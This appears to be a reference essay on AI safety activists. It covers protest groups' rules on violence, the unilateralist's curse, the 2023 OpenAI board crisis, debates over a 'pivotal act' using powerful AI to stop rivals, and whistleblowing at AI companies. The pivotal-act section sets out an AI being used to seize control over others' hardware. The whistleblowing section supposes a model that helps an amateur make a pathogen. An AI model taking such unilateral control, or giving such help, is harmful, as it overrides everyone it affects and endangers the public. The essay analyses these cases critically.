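# Sabotage and unilateral action by AI safety advocates, and the norms of their field

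## The AI safety community, its protest groups and their stated rules

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, company staff, non-profits, forum writers and campaigners who work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Most of what they do is ordinary, such as running experiments, briefing politicians, writing and marching. Some have also leaked information, blockaded company doors or acted without their colleagues' agreement, and in rare cases people with the same fears have turned to sabotage or violence. The community has rules, some written and many unwritten, about how its members may pursue its aims. These field norms determine which acts the community treats as its own, but they differ from group to group, and nobody has the authority to settle them for everyone.

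### Why people expect catastrophe, and why many of them work for AI companies

The fear concerns AI systems that do not yet exist. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than any one person across all domains. Such a system could do AI research itself and develop a more capable successor with little or no human involvement, and that successor could do the same. This process, called recursive self-improvement, might lead quickly to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. If its aims differed from ours, we might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Stop AI, the most radical of the protest groups, argues that no experiment could prove that such a system will never want something that leads to our extinction. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement.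 PauseAI is building it*, base their concern on a weaker claim, that companies are racing towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technology, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Campaigners quote this figure in PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, but it is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

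Many people who believe this work for the AI companies, an approach journalists call the "inside game". According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, safety researchers inside the leading companies have won substantial computing power for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Staff also have leverage because they are hard to replace. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives the example of Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it. That dispute was about military work, and the same leverage might not stop a company's main product. Some company leaders also argue that the race will go on with or without them, and that the outcome would be worse if they dropped out. Critics usually reply that safety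 staff lend respectability to the AI development they fear. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US complained to Transformer that some in the community still sort AI companies into "good guys" and "bad guys" when all of them are in the same race.

### A network without a membership list

The AI safety community consists of company safety teams, university researchers, non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for AI Safety, a few funders, and the campaign groups. No organisation admits people to the community or expels them from it. Much of the debate among its members takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and provides much of the field's money.

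An employer can dismiss somebody, a forum can ban an account and a funder can refuse a grant, but each can exclude a person only from its own organisation, platform or funding. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts that the Center for AI Safety hired the podcast host John Sherman in 2025 as director of public engagement and soon parted with him, because he had once said that the "proper reaction" to the risk was to burn down AI labs. Before the end of the year he had started a new organisation to warn the public about extinction from AI. His departure from the Center may not have settled whether he was still part of the AI safety community.

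Many campaigners also dispute who belongs to the AI safety community, and think safety researchers employed by AI companies are the ones who have left it. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust that helps oversee the AI company Anthropic.

Critics see less variety in the AI safety community than its members do. Drawing on earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, Silva (2026) describes it in *Whose Safety?* as an epistemic community, "dynamic, yet insular", with its own terminology, its own sources of knowledge and overlapping funders. Political scientists use "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and values, standards of evidence and a policy project. Silva examined 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025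 and found that only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of papers on AI ethics. This supports the charge that the community's interests are narrow, but it is weaker evidence about personal and financial ties. Overlapping funding is easy to find, however. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter of March 2023 after which the protest group PauseAI is named. It has since become PauseAI's largest single funder, and it also funds the publisher of Transformer, a newsletter that reports on these groups.

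Some people close to the movement say much the same. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, concluded that most advocacy on AI had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The term "epistemic community" fits the researchers but fits the protest groups badly, because they base their case for being heard on numbers and commitment more than on expertise. A company researcher and a protest volunteer may want the same treaty but share no colleagues, employer or standard of evidence.

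### The protest groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded **PauseAI** in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants a worldwide halt to developing the most capable AI systems until people know how to do so safely and under democratic control. It is organised in more than 15 countries, and its leaders say it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years.

**PauseAI US** is a separate organisation from PauseAI, founded and led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. It educates the public, lobbies elected officials and seeks an international treaty to pause frontier AI development, as she explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*. PauseAI has listed it among its national organisations but has also publicly withdrawn its endorsement.

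Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024, after PauseAI's leaders refused to let them break the law. The group demands a permanent ban on AGI and the destruction of existing general-purpose models. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. The group had five co-leaders in April 2026.

The Stop the AI Race campaign asks only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if all the others do the same. On the eve of its San Francisco march in March 2026, Trazzi expected about 140 people and named Nate Soares of MIRI among the participants (Trazzi, 2026, *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*). The narrow demand attracts people who dislike protests. The writer Robin Sloan joined a later march for that reason, and writes that he would have stayed away from one against AI in general (Sloan, 2026, *Report from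 the march to Stop the AI Race*).

**Pull the Plug.** Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that a march the group organised with PauseAI in London in early 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak. Many came because of concerns about jobs, art or data centres' water use, and Lurken saw "good points" in the worries about both extinction and present harms.

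### What the groups' rules require

Three of the groups have written rules detailed enough to compare. PauseAI has a code of conduct for protesters. PauseAI US stated its rules in November 2025, after police received reports of a threat against OpenAI. *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* (Jacobine, 2025) reproduces the statement. Stop AI's commitments appear in a proposal from around the time it was founded and in later statements.

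| Group | Non-violence | Obeying the law | How the group applies its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Protesters pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression | Protesters accept responsibility for complying with all applicable laws | Protesters report breaches to the organisers |
| PauseAI US, in Jacobine | Volunteers sign an agreement to remain non-violent | The same agreement commits them to following the law | Organisers vet signs and consult the authorities before protests |
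| Stop AI | The group promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does | No commitment; the group plans to barricade entrances | Moderators ban people who talk of violence on its forum |

PauseAI US has the most detailed rules. Its organisers turn away signs with words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence even by accident, and they forbid figurative language that someone might take as a threat. They also assign one volunteer to keep the pavement clear.

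Stop AI differs from both on legality. It practises civil disobedience, which is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy. In its proposal, the group dismisses the personal consequences on the ground that criminal records do not matter "if we're all dead". *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post from 2024, nevertheless sets out a plan to argue in court that the blockades were necessary to prevent imminent harm, which would make them lawful if a court agreed.

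Pull the Plug's position on direct action, meaning protest that obstructs or disrupts its target instead of petitioning an authority, is less clear. Its links to Extinction Rebellion suggest some openness to it. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) lists the group beside an appeal to join people who organise non-violent direct action. But the listing is weak evidence, because it also includes PauseAI, which UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports does not allow direct action. Stop the AI Race promises a "peaceful, nonviolent march" and invites people to bring their families and dogs. This describes the planned march but doesn't show what the organisers would think of a blockade.

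Every group that has stated a rule rejects violence, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Stop AI considers barricading a door non-violent. PauseAI interprets violence much more broadly. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, it argued that attacks on people's character conflict with its commitment to non-violence, which readers took as a reference to Elmore's public condemnations of AI company staff. One commenter on LessWrong found it absurd to class criticism of character as violence, while another thought PauseAI had good reasons for breaking with PauseAI US regardless of that argument. A third claimed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder in the field, refuses money to anything resembling a call for violence, which it defines so broadly that it includes jokes by fictional characters. If that is right, a group's definition of violence can affect its funding.

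The groups justify their rules against violence partly on the grounds that non-violence works better. PauseAI warns protesters in its code that violence is the quickest way to undermine the message, and Stop AI's proposal cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth finding that non-violent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. These passages would do little to restrain someone who came to doubt the evidence or thought AI was a special case. Other statements don't depend on whether non-violence is effective. Stop AI declared in November 2025 that it wished no harm on anyone, including the people who develop superintelligence, and PauseAI US describes its mission as delivering "a moral message, never a threat".

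### Three tests of belonging

The field has no membership list, so deciding whether someone who leaks, blockades or attacks is still within its norms takes some other criterion. People use three, usually without distinguishing between them.

- **Ends.** Does the person aim to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI?
- **Means.** Does the person keep to methods that the field accepts?
- **Recognition.** Do others in the field treat the person as one of their own?

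The ends test is the broadest. It includes anyone with the right fear, even a person whom every organisation would disown, though it may exclude a Pull the Plug marcher who cares only about illustrators' jobs. The result of the means test depends on whose rules one applies, and PauseAI and Stop AI have opposite rules on blockades. Recognition comes closest to how people use the word "community", but it is also the easiest test to manipulate, because after an attack an organisation has a strong incentive to say that the culprit was never really a member. People whose role helps the cause may also be denied recognition. Da Rui and Fournes write that the movement needs radical activists who widen the range of acceptable opinion, yet they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

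Judging whether someone belongs to the AI safety community by their ends, their means or their recognition in the field can give different results. Suppose that Anna, a nurse who has read about extinction risk for two years and belongs to no group, chains herself to the gate of a data centre. Her ends would make her a member. Her means would rule her out under PauseAI's code but not under Stop AI's proposal. She would fail the test of recognition, because nobody in the field has heard of her. If she had instead spent five years at a well-known safety non-profit, and her act and motives were the same, her former colleagues would have to vouch for her or break with her in public, and even breaking with her would concede that she had been one of them.

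### The means of action, in order

The methods below are listed roughly from most to least accepted. A person acting alone can use any of them.

1. **Research, lobbying and lawful protest.** All the groups accept these, though they disagree about which of them does any good.
2. **Unilateral action.** One person or group takes a step with effects on everyone, without the agreement of others who share the aim. Publishing a finding that colleagues would rather hold back is an example. It may be perfectly legal.
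3. **External whistleblowing.** An employee discloses wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the press or the public instead of using the employer's own channels.
4. **Hunger strikes, blockades and other civil disobedience.** A hunger strike need not break any law, but it puts pressure on its target in a way that a march does not. Transformer expected non-violent lawbreaking to be the point at which the movement would split.
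5. **Sabotage.** Someone deliberately damages, or covertly impairs, property, equipment, data or work in order to stop an activity.
6. **Violence against people.** This includes threats as well as attacks such as the one on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in April 2026.

Force by governments does not belong on this list. Several of the groups want a treaty or a ban, which states would have to enforce, but asking a government to use its powers is lobbying.

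## Acting alone when others disagree

Unilateral action and illegal action are different things, though people often condemn them together. Suppose that Maria, a safety researcher, finds a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a popular AI model, and all nine colleagues who have seen the result want to keep it quiet. If she puts it online, she may break no law, but she takes a risk on everyone's behalf that her colleagues had rejected. A blockade that every campaign group had agreed to beforehand would be illegal but not unilateral.

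The AI safety community has a norm against acts like Maria's, though it is closer to advice than to a rule. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the problem, in the version edited by Schubert (2022), suggests that members of a group decide together, deliberate with others before acting, or defer to what the others believe or do. One of its examples is leaks about weapons technology. Nobody can enforce this advice across the field, so its influence depends on the argument for it.

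### The unilateralist's curse

That argument comes from *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but it took only one person who underestimated the harm for rabbits to ruin large areas of farmland.

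Their model has N agents, any of whom can carry out some act alone. The act has a true value, V*, which is positive if the act would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V*. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. An agent acts if their own estimate is above zero.

When the act is harmful, an agent gets it wrong only if the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. One agent then acts by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). All N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts is

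P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

If an act has a true value of −1 and the errors in agents' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an agent goes ahead only when it overestimates the value by more than 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single agent acts with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one agent acts is 0.58 for five agents and 0.82 for ten. The last column of the table applies the same model to an act with a true value of +1.

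| People able to act | Somebody takes a harmful act (true value −1) | Nobody takes a beneficial act (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.82 | Below 0.0001 |

None of these agents is selfish, reckless or biased, and their average estimate tends to be about right. But the most optimistic person decides what happens. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

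The table also shows that having many independent actors helps when the act is a good one, since somebody will almost certainly do it. But nobody knows beforehand whether the act is good. The numbers also depend on how large the harm is compared with the errors. If the true value were −3 instead of −1, the chance that any of five agents would go ahead would be less than 1 per cent. The curse therefore matters most where people's estimates vary about as much as the harm at stake, and people who worry about AI disagree widely. Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, thinks that AI is roughly certain to kill everyone on the present course.

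### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, people who act for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group would no longer act too often.

The simplest approach is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails when the people involved can't identify each other, or when they have talked at length and still disagree. It also fails when the disputed act is sharing the information, since Maria, for example, would have to publish her information to ask everyone online whether she should publish it.

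People who can't talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. Each can ask what the act would be worth if they were the most optimistic of the group and everyone else had decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction when they bid less than their first guess. If the true values of possible acts also vary normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1. In the worked example, four agents who followed this rule would take the harmful act about 9 per cent of the time instead of about half the time. To apply the rule, each agent has to guess how many other people could act.

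Under a third approach, people keep their own opinions and defer only in what they do. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." People might follow existing laws or customs that assign the decision to somebody, or hold a majority vote among those able to act. If a vote is impossible, they can imagine one and act only if they think it would pass. On the model's assumptions, a majority vote among five people would approve the harmful act about 3 per cent of the time, compared with a 58 per cent chance that somebody goes ahead when each acts alone. The vote would also reject the equally beneficial act about 3 per cent of the time, which is a small drawback.

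Scientists have collectively paused research at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The pause lasted until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the research.

### Objections to conforming

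*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people wrongly apply the unilateralist's curse to agents in general, including rational ones. The original paper supports this objection, because an agent who corrects for being the most optimistic member of the group largely escapes the curse. But someone who has spent weeks deciding that only they can see the danger is unlikely to make that correction, and few people know how many others are in the same position.

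The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful in a small field. Members of the AI safety community read the same forums, and Silva's study of conference papers suggests that their interests are narrow. If five people shared exactly the same error, they would behave like one person, and the probability of the harmful act would fall from 0.58 to 0.16. With a correlation of one half, it would be about 0.41. Shared reading therefore makes the curse milder, but it also makes voting a weaker remedy, because five people who have all made the same mistake will vote for it.

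Another complaint is that conformity protects the status quo. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points to a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history gives no clear support for the principle. Many things we now call progress began with people whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his peers with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have told him to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured disclosure. The second reply is risky because someone considering a leak could usually get the result they wanted by choosing who votes.

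There may also be too much conformity already. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may conform by instinct, perhaps by about enough to cancel the curse, in which case a conscious principle would make less sense. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle makes matters worse wherever a group is already biased against acting alone. The strength of that bias probably varies with the act. An employee who decides alone to disclose a danger may lose a salary and a career, and that risk deters people whether or not they have heard of the curse. Someone who posts anonymously risks almost nothing. But a high personal risk doesn't ensure that those who act have good judgement, because the people willing to take it are the most convinced, and they may also be the most mistaken.

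Finally, the group may serve a particular interest. The paper acknowledges that deferring to existing institutions sometimes means deferring to biased ones. A safety researcher at an AI company who consults only colleagues is asking people whose jobs may depend on the answer. Consulting only other protesters has the same problem in the opposite direction. The paper's model assumes that everyone in the group is trying to estimate the same thing, and when they aren't, there is no particular reason to follow the majority.

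### The companies as unilateralists

Activists accused of acting alone reply that a few companies did so first, by trying to build something that could kill everyone without asking everyone's permission. This charge fits the model quite well, since several companies are trying, the effects would fall on people who had no say, and one success is enough. OpenAI's founders had a similar worry. According to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Sam Altman testified in 2026 that he and his co-founders believed no single person should be in charge of AGI.

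The agents in the model care only about the common good, whereas the companies also seek profit. This strengthens the charge, because the hope of profit would push their estimates upwards before any random error. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the law only where universal deference would remove the curse, which limits any defence a company might make by saying that it obeys the law. National laws don't remove the curse for a technology with worldwide effects, because the country with the most optimistic view can still permit it.

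A vote among the companies wouldn't settle the matter either. The paper points out that some agents are unable to act because they judged the act to be bad and so never developed the ability. If ten firms consider building superintelligence and seven decline on principle, a vote among those able to build it includes only the three that were in favour. The paper also suggests there is a moral case for giving a vote to everyone the act affects, though it leaves the question open.

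The companies' better defence is that it matters who builds the technology. In the model, an act has the same value whoever carries it out. Some company leaders deny this when they say that the race would go on without them and end worse. If they are right, they are choosing between building the technology carefully and leaving it to someone careless, which the model doesn't directly describe. However, each company has to judge for itself whether it is the careful one. That judgement could also be wrong, and the company that rates its own caution most highly will be among the most willing to continue.

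The curse also applies when any one agent can block a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. The Stop the AI Race campaign wants each company to commit to a pause if all the others do, so a single refusal would release the rest from their commitment. A firm that refused because it sincerely thought a pause was harmful would be a unilateralist in the paper's sense, like a permanent member of the UN Security Council that vetoes a resolution for the sake of the common good.

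The counter-charge largely succeeds against an attempt to build superintelligence, but it is weaker against present-day products whose harms people can notice and reverse. It does not excuse an activist who acts alone in return. Far more people could damage a company's property than could build a superintelligence, so the most extreme estimate among the potential saboteurs is likely to be further from the truth. The field has a stricter rule against trusting one's own forecast when the act is killing.

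### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Altman as chief executive. It had the authority to do so. OpenAI's announcement (2023) described the board as the governing body for all the company's activities, with a duty to advance the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all humanity. Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares.

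Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner later referred to "all four of us who fired him", Gizmodo reports. The other directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost the chairmanship in the same announcement.

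The board said that after a review it had found Altman "not consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their work, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no example of anything he had hidden or misstated. Mira Murati, the technology chief and the board's choice as interim chief executive, pressed directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Brockman said the same day that he was leaving, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report of three more departures, including the director of research.

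Staff called for Altman's return in a letter, which Sutskever signed although he had just helped remove Altman. He later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reports. Altman returned in less than a week, according to PYMNTS.

Toner gave a fuller defence six months later, in a podcast that Fortune (2024) covered. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. TechYes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired* reports her reason for the secrecy, which was that she expected Altman, if he had any warning, to do everything he could to stop the board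 before it could fire him.

More evidence came out in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Reuters reports that Sutskever testified he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and, at the board's request, had prepared a document about Altman's alleged dishonesty. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reports that Murati testified Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Altman denied trying to deceive the board, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how it had removed him (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that Musk lost, but his case concerned OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so the verdict didn't settle whether the board had been right to remove Altman.

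The board's conduct doesn't match the worked example, because four of the six directors agreed, and a majority vote in an authorised body is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Sutskever would have come much closer to the unilateralist's curse if he had given his document to a newspaper without telling the other directors. The board was unilateral in a wider sense, because it acted for a mission that many other people shared and told almost none of them why it had acted.

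The directors also had to judge whether Altman had been dishonest and whether dismissing him would make things better. The testimony of Murati and Sutskever supports them on the first question, though Altman disputes it. On the second, Murati shared many of the complaints but still wanted him to remain, and she feared that the company would fall apart. Sutskever changed his mind within days, which suggests that he had misjudged the effects of the dismissal more than the facts about Altman. Wider consultation might have corrected that misjudgment.

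But consulting widely would also have warned Altman. Anyone acting against a powerful person faces this problem, and a leaker or saboteur could use the same excuse for telling nobody. Unlike them, the directors had legal power over the decision, but that didn't persuade the staff. The need for surprise also can't explain why the board gave so few reasons after the announcement.

### The pivotal act

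A company that built a safe and very powerful AI would have to decide whether to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Alignment researchers call this a **pivotal act**, though the term has a wider meaning. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its examples include greatly enhancing human intelligence, which needn't involve attacking anyone. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, most people learned the phrase from context and never read the definition.

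Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it to do something large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that could destroy the world. He reasons that suitable chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so within about two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. If the leading groups all hold back, they only gain time, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide. He also argues that a weak, safe AI can't prevent somebody else from building a strong, unsafe one, and that any AI powerful enough to do so is powerful enough to be dangerous.

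His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He also admits it would be the correct answer if it were not an overestimate. His essay is a list of reasons to expect failure. It offers little to anyone planning an attack today, because he thinks people can't solve the problem now without an AI that can do things they can't.

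Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had already argued against planning for such an act in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022). He agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that some unsafe project would probably do so if the world let it continue, but he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should therefore shut down the others by force. In his view, that group would probably have surprising capabilities to show influential outsiders before it reached AGI, and those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

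More distinctively, Critch argues that the intention does harm long before anyone acts on it. A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. As staff move between jobs, other companies learn of the plan, fear an attack and race harder. The company's own staff come to distrust each other, and once they have a powerful system they feel pressure to use it before a rival can stop them. Critch accepts that humanity should have some means of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to prepare it. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AI companies should.

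In the comments, John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the costs of one plan without comparing it to the alternative. He noted that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though its dangers are easy to understand and there are plenty of ideas for regulating it. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without counting the consequences of the intentions leading up to it. Wentworth replied that the question was which plan would reduce the risk of extinction more. He thought aiming for a unilateral act made a pivotal act several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for other people's reactions, but he gave no calculation.

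Another commenter asked what the company would do after destroying the chips. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the factories. To prevent this, the company would need to defeat the world's armies or become a government itself, which doesn't look easier than persuading governments. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes the idea for focusing on hardware and neglecting people and power. Wentworth conceded that destroying the existing chips would not be enough, and suggested that AI-driven propaganda might avoid a war, but a company that controlled the opinions of every government would in effect be ruling them.

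Critch then proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), a "pivotal process" in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is a much more secure internet, together with a distributed network of devices that disable any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky responded by asking who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer.

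Both men's arguments partly resemble the unilateralist's curse. Yudkowsky fears a growing number of groups, each able to destroy the world by mistake, and in the model the probability that at least one does so approaches 1 as the number grows. A pivotal act would reduce that number. But the company carrying it out would first have to decide that its own AI was safe enough to use, and the first company to decide this might be the one that most overestimated its own work.

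## Whistleblowing outside internal channels

If an AI company overrates the safety of its own work, its employees are likely to notice before outsiders do. Suppose Tomas tests models at such a company and finds that one due for release next week gives an amateur real help in making a pathogen. His manager has left the result out of the safety report.

Tomas could report this inside the company, to another manager, the legal department or the board. He could also tell a regulator, go to a journalist, or publish the result himself. An internal report leaves the company in charge of what happens next. A regulator can demand documents and order changes without making anything public. A journalist will usually check the story and can leave out details that would help somebody make the pathogen, though journalists also want a story that people will read. If Tomas publishes the result himself, nobody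 can correct him first. This route is also the most exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because every colleague who has seen the result could post it.

Newspapers use "whistleblower" loosely, for almost anyone who leaves an AI company and criticises it, even if that person discloses nothing confidential. An employee who resigns and announces that he no longer trusts the company could hurt it more than a leak would, but he would have much less to justify because he would not have revealed anything he had promised to keep secret.

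Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, distinguishes confidential information from trade secrets in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Confidential information is anything non-public about a company. Trade secrets are the part of it that another organisation could use to copy the company's systems. For example, if managers say in meetings that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions, that is confidential but not a trade secret.

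### When disclosure is justified

Most philosophical discussion starts from conditions that the business ethicist Richard De George set out in the early 1980s in writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. On his account, employees may go public if the company's product or policy will seriously and considerably harm the public, and they have told their immediate superior and then exhausted the internal channels, up to the board if necessary. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that disclosure will lead to the necessary change.

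Later writers often excuse people from using internal channels that are plainly futile or too slow for the danger. They also tend to require that an employee have good evidence before any disclosure and reveal no more than its purpose needs. Tomas could meet all these conditions. He has the test results, he can go to the board this week, and if the board ignores him, he can tell a regulator what the model does without publishing the instructions it gave.

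The evidence condition is much harder to meet for the most common fears in the AI safety community. A whistleblower can document that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but not that a superintelligence will escape control in three years. An impartial observer might read everything the company has and remain unconvinced of that prediction.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in the 1990s that De George's approach puts too much weight on preventing harm, since many admired whistleblowers prevented none. Davis bases the duty on complicity. In his view, employees should reveal what they know when they justifiably believe that their organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that their work will contribute to it if they keep quiet. His account applies rather well to AI researchers, because many of them are building the systems they fear.

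In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas argues that leaking state secrets needs special justification because it is a kind of political vigilantism. A legitimate state gives certain people the authority to decide what stays secret. A leaker overrides them on private judgement to challenge how the state allocates or uses power, much as a vigilante takes over the work of the police. Good motives don't remove this objection, but Delmas thinks a leak can be justified if the leaker observes suitable constraints and reveals something the public ought to know about and debate.

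Her argument is about governments and only partly applies to companies. Voters never gave AI companies the authority to decide what people may know about a possible catastrophe, so overriding a company's decision is less serious than overriding a government's. But the employee signed a contract, and a company may hold secrets that would be dangerous for anyone to have.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

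Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022. He left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI expected departing staff to sign an agreement. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who saw a copy, wrote that it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Those who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned.

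Kokotajlo refused. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that nearly $2 million was at stake. He estimated at the time that it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

After Vox published the story in May 2024, Altman apologised and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reports that within days Vox had obtained company documents suggesting that he did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* describes how, when one leaver consulted a lawyer instead of signing, the company stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said that it could prevent him from selling it. OpenAI said in its defence that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, a claim Futurism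 sets against Kokotajlo's account. That may well be true, but nearly everyone obeyed the threat, so the company didn't need to carry it out.

OpenAI then changed its terms and released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides. More of them began to talk, including, according to The Decoder, Jacob Hilton, who had signed the agreement about a year earlier, and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, who warned that technology companies can weaken their critics by dividing them.

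Kokotajlo did not leak anything. He was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised OpenAI when he joined, and he only declined to take on a further obligation. Whoever gave Vox the documents is better described as a whistleblower. That leak closely fits the usual conditions, since the documents proved a specific practice that made it harder for people to warn the public, and exposing it did not require revealing technical secrets.

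The community treated Kokotajlo's refusal as a public service. One admirer proposed that safety funders repay some of what he stood to lose, to encourage others to do the same. Another argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should be ineligible for leadership in the field. One objection was that confidentiality agreements are normal and the problem is bans on criticism, especially secret ones. Several people began publicly listing the agreements they had signed. Kokotajlo himself wasn't sure his sacrifice had been worth it.

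He used the freedom he had kept to tell Fortune (2024) in August 2024 that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI remained, and that the others seemed to be "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated protest.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

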